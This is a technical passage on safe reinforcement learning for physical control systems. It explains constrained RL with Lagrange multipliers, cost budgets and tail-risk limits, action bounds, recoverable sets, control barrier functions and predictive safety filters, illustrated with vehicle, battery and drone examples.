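Lagrangian methods rest on the assumption that a suitable weight exists. For constrained problems in general it may not. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that for CMDPs the best return within the budget equals the value that the Lagrangian gives at the best multiplier:

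max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ) = min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ).

The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that stays strictly under the budget.

The best achievable return is a concave function of the budget because policies can be mixed. Suppose policy A has a return of 10 with no unsafe steps, and policy B has a return of 20 with 50 unsafe steps. Using each in half of all runs gives a return of 15 with 25 unsafe steps, on average. The proof mixes the policies' discounted frequencies of states and actions, and relies on the fact that a single policy can produce any such mixture. The slope of the function at each budget is the right multiplier for that budget, which in this example is 10/50 = 0.2.

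At λ = 0.2, however, A, B and all their mixtures have the same value, as in Massiani and colleagues' example with a penalty of exactly 10. If a network could learn only these two behaviours, training might alternate between no unsafe steps and 50 as λ moved above and below 0.2. The average over training would be 25, but the network saved at the end could have learned either behaviour. The theorem establishes only that two numbers are equal, so a policy trained with the right multiplier may still exceed the budget.

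The theorem also gives little assurance that training will find a good policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from it that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. But ordinary learning with neural networks has no general guarantee of finding the best policy either. Paternain and colleagues have to assume a learning algorithm that comes close to the maximum for every λ. They also assume a network that can approximate any policy to within an error ε, and their bound on the resulting loss grows with ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. As they acknowledge, most policy networks output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action. Such a network cannot represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise.

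The paper's small experiment shows the effect. A simulated agent had to reach a goal and, with 99% probability, avoid an unsafe bridge. The gap vanished when the problem was solved exactly for each multiplier, and it shrank more slowly when the agent took a single learning step per multiplier. The agent could not learn the task when its policy had to treat each large block of the map as one location.

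The theorem does not cover a budget of zero, which most people would want for collisions, because no policy can have a cost below zero and so none can stay below the budget. The gap can also reappear when the dynamics are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must allow for the worst case. The gap in this example is zero only if the range shrinks to a single value.

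### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

Mixing policies also shows why the optimal policy uses up its budget. Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per run. A cautious policy has a return of 20 with 15 unsafe steps per run, and a reckless one has a return of 30 with 115. Using the reckless policy in one run out of ten raises the average to exactly 25 unsafe steps and the average return to 21, so the cautious policy was not optimal. The same argument applies to any policy that leaves part of the budget unused, if a more dangerous policy has a higher return.

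Trained networks tend to finish with costs near the budget. When Spoor and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 on four navigation tasks, final costs under the ordinary multiplier update rose from 7.8–9.6 to 19.9–26.7. In the nine tasks of *CSPO*, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier finished with costs of 22.0–30.5 for a budget of 25.

Hard limits on the state have a similar effect. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, describe fast charging as a problem where the best policy stays at the constraints until the charge is complete. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a simple system such as a room whose temperature must stay in a safe range. Their controllers follow a linear rule as long as the expected next temperature is inside the range. Otherwise they choose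 the heating or cooling that puts that expected temperature on the edge of the range.

The limit in that study applies to the expected temperature, so when the expected temperature is at the limit, symmetric noise pushes the actual temperature past it half the time. If the noise is bounded, engineers can allow for it by setting this limit far enough inside the real one. A policy that operates at a limit needs a similar margin for estimation errors.

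### What an average of 25 allows

Robots that behave very differently can meet the same budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run, averaged over runs. One might spend 25 steps of every run in the hazard zone, while another might complete 39 runs without an unsafe step and spend the whole of the fortieth in the zone.

The distribution of costs across runs can be quite skewed. In a task with a simulated car that had to reach goals, *Saute RL* measured an average cost of 13.7 for a PID Lagrangian method, which would easily satisfy a budget of 25. But a tenth of the runs had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had 83 or more.

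Published results usually also average over several trained policies, but an engineer deploys only one. On another task with a budget of 25, the PID policies of Spoor and colleagues had an average cost of 24.85, with a standard deviation of 8.39 across ten training runs, so about half of the policies probably exceeded the budget.

Counting steps also ignores how serious each violation is. A robot 1 mm inside the forbidden zone and a robot 1 m inside it each add one to the cost per step. A cost that grows with the depth of the violation fixes this, but many shallow violations can then add up to the same total as one deep one.

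### Limits on every step and on the worst runs

A *state-wise* constraint applies to each step separately. The survey by Zhao and colleagues defines the problem as maximising return subject to c(x, a) ≤ w at every step of every run, where w is the largest permitted cost. A run with a thousand steps has a thousand constraints, so one multiplier is no longer enough. Some methods train a second network that outputs a different multiplier for each state.

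Another approach is to limit only the largest violation in a run. Standard algorithms learn sums, so they can't handle a maximum directly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the maximum into a sum by recording only the increases in the maximum so far. If a robot's depth in the forbidden zone is 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3 cm on successive steps, the increases are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0 cm, which add up to the maximum of 5 cm. The policy must receive the maximum so far as an extra input.

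Their method limits the mean of the maximum plus k times its variance to w, because limiting the mean alone would still allow a few runs with very large violations. By a standard inequality, the maximum then stays below w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²V + 1), where V is the smallest variance that any policy has. With V = 4 cm² and k = 5, that probability is 99%. The guarantee requires no model of the machine and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but this generality makes it conservative. If the policy's variance is 4 cm², the mean has to be 20 cm below the limit, which is ten standard deviations. For a normal distribution, 2.3 standard deviations would give the same probability. Training also has to estimate both the mean and the variance from samples.

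*Tail-risk* constraints limit the average cost over the worst runs. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), for example the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. For the robot that clips a corner every time, this is 25. For the robot with one wholly unsafe run in 40, it is 250, because a quarter of its worst runs have a cost of 1,000. Only the first robot meets a CVaR limit of 25. CVaR is harder to estimate than an average over all runs, since the worst 10% of 20 runs is only two.

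*Saute RL* proposes a different approach, which includes the remaining budget in the state, so that the policy can become more careful as it runs out. The car task shows what these methods can add:

| Method | Task score | Average cost | Exceeded in 10% of runs | Exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR constraint | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
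| Remaining budget in the state | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the violations disappeared here, and the score fell by about 5%. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one task, and the same idea did much worse in a broader test.

A per-step constraint cannot always replace a budget. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a per-step constraint on eight tasks designed for cumulative budgets. The constraint reduced violations substantially overall, but on a task where a car has to press buttons, one version with a fixed weight either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward.

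### Current results

The most widely used test suite is Safety-Gymnasium, in which simulated robots navigate to goals among hazards or run under a speed limit. *CRAX* is a faster successor that runs on graphics processors. Tomilin and colleagues used it to train eight algorithms on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten runs of 500 million steps each for every combination. They called a result safe if the average cost was below 25.

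| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Safe results | Highest safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Remaining budget in the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits on each policy update | 83% | 6 |
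| CRPO | Switches between improving reward and reducing cost | 58% | 3 |

The ordinary Lagrange multiplier was the most reliable method but rarely earned the most reward. It was also far safer than subtracting the cost from the reward. Yun and colleagues, however, found a well-chosen penalty safer than two budget methods. Different standards may explain part of this conflict, because Yun and colleagues counted only runs without any violation, and a method with a budget above zero is not trained to avoid every violation.

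The reward rankings can change with a single hyperparameter. On one task, changing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader. Policies that received camera images instead of exact measurements earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the budget.

All of these methods can fail on harder tasks. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested FOCOPS, P3O and a third algorithm, CUP, on a simulated racing circuit with a budget of 25. All three stayed within the budget at the easiest level. At the next level, every training run exceeded it, with average costs from 45 to 133, and no policy completed a single stage of the route. Training lasted only a million steps, so longer training might have helped.

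Violations during training are a separate problem. Stooke and colleagues explain that convergence proofs require the multiplier λ to change more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. If the right multiplier in the earlier example were 5, the policy would have to exceed its budget by 20 unsafe steps per run for six rounds, or 120 runs, before λ reached that value. Even *CSPO*, which is designed for quick recovery, took an average of four to seven rounds to bring a simulated running robot back within its budget, depending on how sensitive the cost was to changes in the policy.

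These experiments also assume that the program counts violations correctly, and *CSPO* leaves delayed and noisy cost signals to future work. If the count comes from an estimate x̂ that misses a fifth of the unsafe steps, a policy that appears to take 25 unsafe steps really takes about 31.

As a precaution, designers can train with a stricter budget than the real one, as Spoor and colleagues suggest might be done. In their results, the resulting reduction in return varied between tasks. Lowering the budget from 25 to 10 made no clear difference for a robot driving in circles, whose return was about 42 with either budget, but it cut the return from 22.8 to 6.6 for a robot crossing a field of hazards to reach its goals.

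## How action bounds decide which speeds are safe

Penalties and budgets affect a policy only through training, so a badly trained policy can still output any action. An action bound applies from the first step of training and, if it is fixed like the battery charger's 10 A limit, needs no estimate of the state. But it limits only the action, and most safety requirements concern the state. A tighter bound can also make a machine less safe.

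### Keeping the output in range

A network's raw output u can be any number. The usual way to bound it is to apply the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and to stretch the result over the permitted range. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the formula as

a = (a_max − a_min)/2 · tanh(u) + (a_max + a_min)/2.

The formula 5 tanh(u) + 5, where u is the policy's output, keeps the current between 0 and 10 A. An output of 0 gives 5 A, an output of 1 gives 8.8 A, and an output of 3 gives 9.98 A.

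Clipping is simpler, since it replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, but it can stop learning. Suppose the limit is 10 A, the raw output is 12 A, and 8 A would be better. A slightly smaller output is still clipped to 10 A, so the gradient of the critic's value with respect to the raw output is zero, and training doesn't lower the output. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses tanh for this reason on a simulated underwater robot.

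Tanh also weakens the gradient, though never to zero. On the scale from −1 to 1, it multiplies the gradient by 1 − a², which is 0.19 at an action of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. This did little harm in a test from *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026), where a simulated cart has to stop at a target in the shortest time. Like emergency braking, the task calls for extreme actions. The best policy uses full thrust one way and then the other, and scores −30.3. Ordinary SAC reached −31.6. When Shamass restored the lost gradient, the policy used nearly full thrust 99% of the time but failed to reverse it at the right moment, and the score fell to −195.5.

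A *rate limit* bounds the change in the action from one step to the next. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, build it into the output:

a = a_prev + R · u/√(1 + u²),

where R is the rate limit or the remaining distance to the action bound, whichever is smaller. If the charger's last current was 9.5 A and the rate limit is 1 A per step, the next current can rise by at most 0.5 A or fall by at most 1 A. The policy needs the previous action as an input, because the same output now has a different effect depending on what came before.

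Whether the critic takes the limit into account matters more than how smooth the limit is. On a simulated running robot with tight rate limits, SAC had an average return of 1,798 when a separate step clipped the actions and the critic did not account for the clipping. The return rose to 3,796 when the critic did account for it, and to 4,290 with the smooth formula, though this second gain is within the spread between training runs. The smooth method's return on this robot, which needs large joint movements to run, was about 40% lower with the tight limits than with looser ones.

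Changing a bound abruptly can also undo what a policy has learned. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that clipping a robot arm's actions to smaller motions can make training collapse, whereas shrinking the action scale gradually works. *SATA* (2025) instead raises a legged robot's torque limits step by step as it learns.

### Why policies switch between extremes

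Trained policies often choose actions at or near their bounds. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* with a classical result from optimal control. In many machines, force enters the equations of motion linearly. If the reward doesn't penalize the action itself, each extra newton changes the return by the same amount, so the best force is always the largest one in the better direction. Control engineers call this *bang-bang* control. With a quadratic penalty on force, as with a quadratic penalty on violations, the optimum can lie between the extremes.

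Seyde and colleagues then replaced the usual policies with ones that could output only the two extremes. Across four algorithms and a range of simulated robots, the restricted policies generally performed about as well as the originals, many of which had converged to nearly the same behaviour. Sensor noise and delays affected both about equally. These results come from simulation, however, and constant switching wears out real motors. Penalizing large actions makes the behaviour smoother, but where rewards were rare, the penalty also stopped ordinary policies from exploring, so they never found the reward.

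The way training rewards exploration also affects how often a policy issues commands near its limits. In He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, a simulated walker with 80 muscles, trained using PPO with clipping, made 89% of its muscle commands within 5% of a limit. Removing random exploration still left 84%, so it was not the main cause. With tanh instead of clipping, the share was 71% when the entropy bonus was computed from the raw outputs, 30% without a bonus, and 19% when the bonus was computed from the executed actions. Raw outputs can be widely spread, and so earn a large bonus, even if tanh maps nearly all of them close to a limit.

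For a vehicle approaching a wall, the fastest policy is full throttle, then full braking at the last possible moment, which depends on the brakes.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a vehicle is at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, and can brake at no more than b. Full braking stops it after v/b seconds, and in that time it covers v²/(2b). It can avoid the wall only if

v² ≤ 2bd.

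At d = 40 m and b = 5 m/s², the highest safe speed is 20 m/s. Lowering the braking bound b to 2.5 m/s² reduces that speed to 14.1 m/s.

The safe set here is every state with d ≥ 0, at any speed. The recoverable set contains only the states that also satisfy v² ≤ 2bd. A vehicle can therefore be in the safe set and still be unable to avoid the wall. At 25 m/s with 40 m to go, it needs 62.5 m to stop and will hit the wall at 15 m/s even under full braking. Halving the braking bound b leaves the safe set unchanged but lowers the highest recoverable speed at 40 m from 20 to 14.1 m/s.

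A rate limit on the brakes also lowers the highest safe speed. If braking takes one second to build up evenly from zero to 5 m/s², the highest safe speed at 40 m drops from 20 to 17.7 m/s. The state must then also include the current braking force, because a vehicle that is already braking can safely go faster at the same distance.

Tighter limits on throttle, unlike tighter limits on braking, raise the highest safe speed. The table gives the highest speed the vehicle can have at 40 m and still stop in time if the policy wrongly applies full throttle for half a second and then brakes as hard as it can.

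| Maximum throttle (m/s²) | Maximum braking (m/s²) | Highest speed that survives the mistake (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 12.2 |

Reducing the throttle makes the same mistake less harmful but slows the vehicle, while reducing the braking makes the mistake much more harmful. A cautious engineer might halve both by multiplying the policy's output by 0.5. Every action is then gentler, but the vehicle is less able to recover, and its highest safe speed falls from 16.2 to 12.2 m/s.

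Bounding throttle and braking separately is better. With limits of 1 m/s² for throttle and 5 m/s² for braking, the tanh formula becomes 3 tanh(u) − 2. An untrained network with outputs near zero then brakes at about 2 m/s², which is a convenient starting point.

### Experiments with tighter and looser limits

In *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023) trained simulated race cars with TD3 and varied the upper bound on the speed action from 4 to 8 m/s. With an ordinary reward, the cars completed every test lap at a limit of 4 m/s, half of them at 6 m/s and none at 8 m/s. The higher limit made safe driving harder to learn, even though a car limited to 8 m/s can drive any lap that a car limited to 4 m/s can. A reward for following a precomputed racing line raised completion at 8 m/s to 40%. These percentages are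 rough, because in another experiment on the same track, cars trained with the ordinary reward finished under a quarter of laps at 6 m/s.

*HiFAR* (2025) tested how well a simulated humanoid robot gets up after a fall when its motors are weakened. At 85% of full torque, it got up every time. At 75%, it still always got up from its front, but only six times out of ten from its back. With weaker corrective actions, the learned policy could recover from fewer states, though a policy trained at 75% torque might have found another way up.

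Slowing all actions slightly seems to have little effect on the collision rate. In a target-tracking task, *TRACE* (2026) scaled down all actions by a small amount, and the collision rate changed by +1.09, +0.07 and −1.45 percentage points in three runs. The two effects of a bound may have cancelled out, or the slowdown may have been too small to matter. The experiment did not test a large slowdown.

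Recovery is often easier in simulators than in reality. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that driving policies in a simulator without acceleration limits learned to avoid collisions by braking and swerving at the last second, far more sharply than even aggressive human drivers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses a cruise-control task with relative accelerations of up to 100 m/s². At that limit, a vehicle closing at 20 m/s stops within 2 m, compared with 40 m at 5 m/s², so a controller could look safe in this task and still crash a real car.

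### When a bound on actions guarantees a limit on states

A fixed action bound guarantees a state limit only if every permitted sequence of actions respects that limit. For the vehicle and the wall, the worst permitted sequence is full throttle throughout, and any throttle above zero eventually leads to a crash. Similarly, the best method of Liao and colleagues never broke a joint's rate limit in simulation, but one humanoid robot still fell in 48.7% of test runs on rough ground.

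Fixed bounds work for machines that return towards a safe condition by themselves. In the battery model of Park and colleagues, for example, a cell loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings. Suppose the surroundings are at 25 °C and each watt of steady heating warms the cell by 2 °C. A cell that starts below 47 °C and never produces more than 11 W then stays below 47 °C, whatever the policy does. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) applies the same principle to a more complex system by letting the policy choose only among controller settings that keep the system stable.

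However, the guarantee depends on the model, and the same current can produce more heat as a cell ages. A fixed current bound also works poorly for the voltage limit, because voltage rises with the state of charge as well as with the current. A current low enough for the end of the charge would charge the cell needlessly slowly at the beginning.

The alternative is to recompute the bound at every step. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) does this for a car following another, with the condition

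gap + v_L²/(2b) − v_F²/(2b) > minimum gap,

where v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leading and following cars. (The gap itself must also exceed the minimum.) At 25 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², the follower needs 22.5 m plus the minimum gap. The bound permits only accelerations that keep this condition true. It assumes that both cars can brake equally hard. If the follower manages only 4 m/s², it really needs 38.1 m. The calculation also uses the gap and both speeds, so an error in any of them moves the bound.

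Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, derived such bounds for a robot arm with limits on each joint's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Checking only the next step is not enough, because a joint can be within its limits and already moving too fast to stop before the end of its range. Their method therefore works out the largest acceleration from which the joint can still stop in time, and stretches the policy's output over the range that remains. They trained a simulated arm to move as fast as possible and compared this with two kinds of penalty over 1,000 runs each:

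| Method | Average speed (best possible: 0.92) | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed bounds | 0.91 | 0.0% |
| Reward falls gradually above half the limit | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Reward is zero during a violation | 0.71 | 52.7% |

The action bounds produced the fastest and safest policy. Zero reward is a mild penalty for a violation, and a heavier one would probably have prevented more of them, but the difference in speed was large. With an accurate bound, the policy can go right up to the limit without first having to learn from penalties where it is.

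Clipping can cause problems again when the bounds are recomputed. In the driving simulator of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the policy picks from 13 fixed steering commands, and the sharpest comfortable turn shrinks with the square of the speed. At high speed, clipping therefore changes most of the commands to one of the two limits of the permitted range. Spreading the 13 commands over the currently permitted range instead kept comfort violations below 1%, and the cars navigated better than with clipping.

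### Finding the recoverable set without a formula

A braking car and a single joint are simple enough for a formula. For other machines, Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints*, compute the set step by step. They start with the safe set and keep only the states from which some permitted action leads back into it under any disturbance within known bounds. They repeat this with the smaller set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the machine can stay safe for at least k steps.

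For the vehicle at 40 m, with one-second steps and braking of 5 m/s², the highest speed still considered safe is 42.5 m/s after one round, 25 after two, 20.8 after three and 20 after four, and it doesn't change after that. Checking only one second ahead would therefore allow more than twice the safe speed. The method assumes that the controller knows the current state and that the equations of motion are linear within each of several regions. Yun and colleagues note that the largest set of safe states is difficult to compute for nonlinear systems with limited actions.

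Training can approximate the set of recoverable states. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) trains a network to output a risk value for each state. In its simplest form, the value is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the current policy first breaks a limit. At γ = 0.99, a violation 20 steps away gives 0.82, and a state from which the policy never breaks a limit gives zero. The zero-risk states can be far fewer than the recoverable ones. If a policy never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², only speeds up to 14.1 m/s have zero risk at 40 m, even in a vehicle that could stop from 20 m/s. In an emergency-braking test, the learned boundary followed the reference boundary over most of the state space. The final policy stayed safe from every starting state tested, and its score averaged 1.05% below the optimum.

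## Correcting unsafe actions with a safety filter

The recomputed bounds for cars and robot joints are simple examples of a *safety filter*, a component between the policy and the machine that changes an action when it cannot confirm that the action is safe. The policy then only has to perform well, and engineers can focus their checks on the filter.

This division is attractive because policies are hard to check. Even the battery charger's small network has about 41,000 parameters, and nobody can tell from them what current it will choose in a rare situation. A filter can consist of a few equations that stay the same when the policy changes. It also has an easier task. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, note that a filter must keep the machine safe but need not control it well, and that the same filter could overrule a student driver.

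### The barrier condition

Control theory writes the action as u and often describes a machine by

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes when the action is zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of action. The safety function h then changes at the rate ∇h(x)(f(x) + g(x)u), where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how strongly h depends on each part of the state.

We could forbid h from ever decreasing, but then a vehicle could never approach a wall. A *control barrier function* (CBF) allows h to decrease, but more and more slowly towards the edge of the safe set:

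∇h(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = kh, then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−kt), which never reaches zero, so a machine that starts inside the safe set stays there.

For h to be a valid CBF, some permitted action must satisfy the condition in every safe state. Consider again the vehicle at distance d from a wall, with speed v, maximum braking b = 5 m/s² and maximum throttle 3 m/s². The obvious choice, h = d, changes at the rate −v. The acceleration u does not appear in this rate, so the condition cannot separate good actions from bad ones. A better choice is the distance that would remain after full braking, h = d − v²/(2b). Its rate of change is −v − vu/b, and the condition becomes

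u ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

At 40 m and 15 m/s, h is 17.5 m. With k = 1 per second, the vehicle may still accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s². At 18 m/s, it must brake at 2.9 m/s² or more, and at 20 m/s, where h is zero, it must brake fully. The condition never requires more than full braking, because full braking keeps this h constant. A smaller k makes the filter more cautious. With k = 0.5, the vehicle would have to brake at 2.1 m/s² or more at 15 m/s.

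A less careful choice of h can require more braking than the vehicle is capable of. Take a two-second rule, h = d − 2v. At 30 m and 15 m/s, h is zero and the condition requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which is beyond the brakes' limit, even though the vehicle needs only 22.5 m to stop. At 50 m and 25 m/s, h is also zero, so the state counts as safe, but the vehicle needs 62.5 m to stop and will hit the wall.

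Digital controllers act in steps, so Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, use the condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

At η = 0.9, h may lose 90% of its value in one step, and at η = 0.5 it may lose half.

### Finding the nearest permitted action

A CBF filter looks for the permitted action closest to the policy's action u_π:

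minimise ‖u − u_π‖²

subject to ∇h(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

This is a quadratic program, meaning the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in the unknown u. The constraints are linear even if f, g and h are complicated, because the filter evaluates all three at the current state before solving for u.

When the policy controls a single action, the filter clips it to the safe range. If the policy requests full throttle at 40 m and 15 m/s, the filter reduces the acceleration from 3 to 0.8 m/s². With several actions, the filter can change only the unsafe part of a command. Suppose a robot accepts velocity commands and is 20 cm from the edge of a round obstacle. With k = 2 per second, it may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the policy requests 0.7 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.7 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves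 the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot moves past the obstacle.

If no action within the bounds satisfies the condition, the program has no solution. Engineers often add a slack variable, which relaxes the condition at a heavy penalty, so that the filter always returns some action. But the guarantee does not hold for any step where the slack is above zero.

### Planning an escape at every step

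For complicated machines, a valid h can be very hard to find. Wabersich and Zeilinger's *predictive safety filter* searches for a safe way to continue instead:

1. The filter receives the current state and the policy's action.
2. It looks for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's. All actions must respect their bounds, and all predicted states must respect the limits. The last state must lie in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe from then on.
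3. If such a plan exists, the machine executes its first action.
4. If not, the filter plans over only the steps that remain of the last successful plan, whose unused part is already one solution. When those steps run out, the terminal controller takes over.

The filter doesn't require computing the whole recoverable set in advance, but a short plan can make it block safe actions. Suppose the terminal set contains only states where the vehicle is stopped, and the plan has five one-second steps. After the policy's action, four seconds remain for braking at 5 m/s². The filter therefore limits the vehicle to 20 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall. A longer plan would raise this limit but take more computation at every step. A larger terminal set could also raise it, but would take more work to compute in advance.

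The procedure above assumes an exact model. If the model is uncertain, the range of possible states widens along the plan. The full version of the filter tightens the limits on the planned states as this range widens, so that the true state stays within the original limits with a chosen probability.

*Backup control barrier functions* also rely on an escape, but the designer fixes it in advance by choosing a backup policy, such as full braking, that respects the action bounds. The filter simulates this policy from the current state. The new barrier function is the smallest value of h along the simulated path, which must end in a set that the backup policy can keep the machine inside. Following the backup policy never lowers this value, so at least one permitted action always satisfies the condition.

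If the vehicle's backup policy is full braking, the smallest distance along the path is d − v²/(2b), the same function as before. A backup policy with gentler braking would still be safe, but it would lower the permitted speed, as a tighter braking bound does.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) trains the backup policy with reinforcement learning, using a penalty for unsafe states and the worst model consistent with the data. The filter allows an action only if the backup policy's expected penalty from the next state stays below a threshold. The guarantee covers a finite number of steps, because unbounded random disturbances can eventually push a machine out of its safe set whatever the policy does.

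### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hanna Krasowski and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to keep unsafe actions from the machine:

| Method | What happens to an unsafe action | What the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A fixed safe action takes its place | A test for one action, and a fallback |
| Projection | The nearest permitted action takes its place | An optimisation at every step |
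| Masking | The policy cannot choose it | The whole set of permitted actions |

Replacement might bring the robot beside the obstacle to a full stop, while projection lets it slide past. Masking is easy when a policy chooses from a short list of actions. It is harder for continuous actions because the permitted set can have an irregular shape, although Kiemel and Kröger's method of scaling the policy's output to the permitted range works for single joints.

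In the survey's tests on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, replacement performed best, even though projection changes the action less. One possible reason is that projection picks an action that only just satisfies the condition, so the filter has to intervene again at the next step, whereas a fallback usually takes the machine further from the limit.

Repeated interventions can also cause *chattering*, in which the machine moves in jerks because the policy keeps driving it toward the limit and the filter keeps correcting the action.

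### Training with the filter in place

If engineers add a filter only after training, the policy has to control a machine that responds differently from the one it trained on. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied this in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the drone would break them if it followed the path exactly.

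The researchers trained PPO with and without a predictive filter, five times for each setting. When they used the filter in training, it corrected every action, and the reward fell with the squared size of the correction. Every run also started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Training steps with a violation | Final return with filter | Final return without filter |
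|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The filter nearly eliminated violations in training. The remaining 0.22% came from slack, which the researchers added so that the filter would always find a plan. In the final tests, no policy violated a limit while the filter was active. Training with the filter also reduced chattering. At weight 1, the norm that measures how abruptly the motor commands changed fell from 16.4 to 7.5. The gain in return over the best penalty was small compared with the spread of about 14 between tests.

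The last column shows how much a policy can depend on its filter. At a correction weight of 1, removing the filter cut the return from 214.1 to 31.2. The policy had trained only with corrected actions, and the light penalty did little to discourage unsafe ones. At weight 10, removing the filter left the average return unchanged but made it vary far more, and the policy still violated the limits. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the damage if the filter fails, but the filter is still necessary.

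The filter made each training step take about five times as long because it had to solve a planning problem, but the policy passed a return of 200 after 2.5 times fewer steps. This tradeoff is worthwhile on real hardware, where steps are harder to collect, but the benefit is less clear in a fast simulator.

The researchers then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each five times on a real Crazyflie drone with the filter active. The policy trained with the filter had a return of 316.1, compared with 311.7 for one trained with only a violation penalty and 263.5 for one trained with neither. Most of the improvement on the real drone therefore seems to come from discouraging unsafe actions during training, which a simple penalty can also do.

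### Projecting a battery's charging current

*Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Optimization of Battery Fast-Charging Protocols* (Chowdhury, Al-Wahaibi and Lu, 2024) applies projection to a simulated battery cell with limits of 45 °C and 4.3 V. The policy, trained with TD3, charges the cell from 10% to 80%. The filter predicts temperature and voltage ten seconds ahead using Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction an error bar. It then finds the current closest to the policy's choice that keeps the upper ends of both error bars within the limits.

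Without the filter, the final policy charged the cell in 16.83 minutes, but almost every training run broke the limits. With the filter, the final policy took 18.83 minutes, about 12% longer, and stayed within both limits. The filter could not protect the first five training runs, which supplied the data for its models. These runs used random currents and violated the limits, so on a real battery the data would have to come from a safer source.

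Chowdhury and colleagues next raised the surrounding temperature gradually from 10 to 36 °C and let the cell age. A filter needs an accurate model to correct a policy's mistakes, but this filter's fixed models no longer predicted the temperature correctly, and the cell overheated. Park and colleagues' penalised policies had failed on an aged cell for a similar reason.

An adaptive version of the filter solved this problem by learning the fixed models' errors anew during each charge. It kept the cell within its limits as conditions changed, but it charged more slowly, taking 22 minutes even under constant conditions. The newly learned models only shift the predictions, and the error bars still come from the fixed models because a single charge provides too little data to produce useful new error bars.

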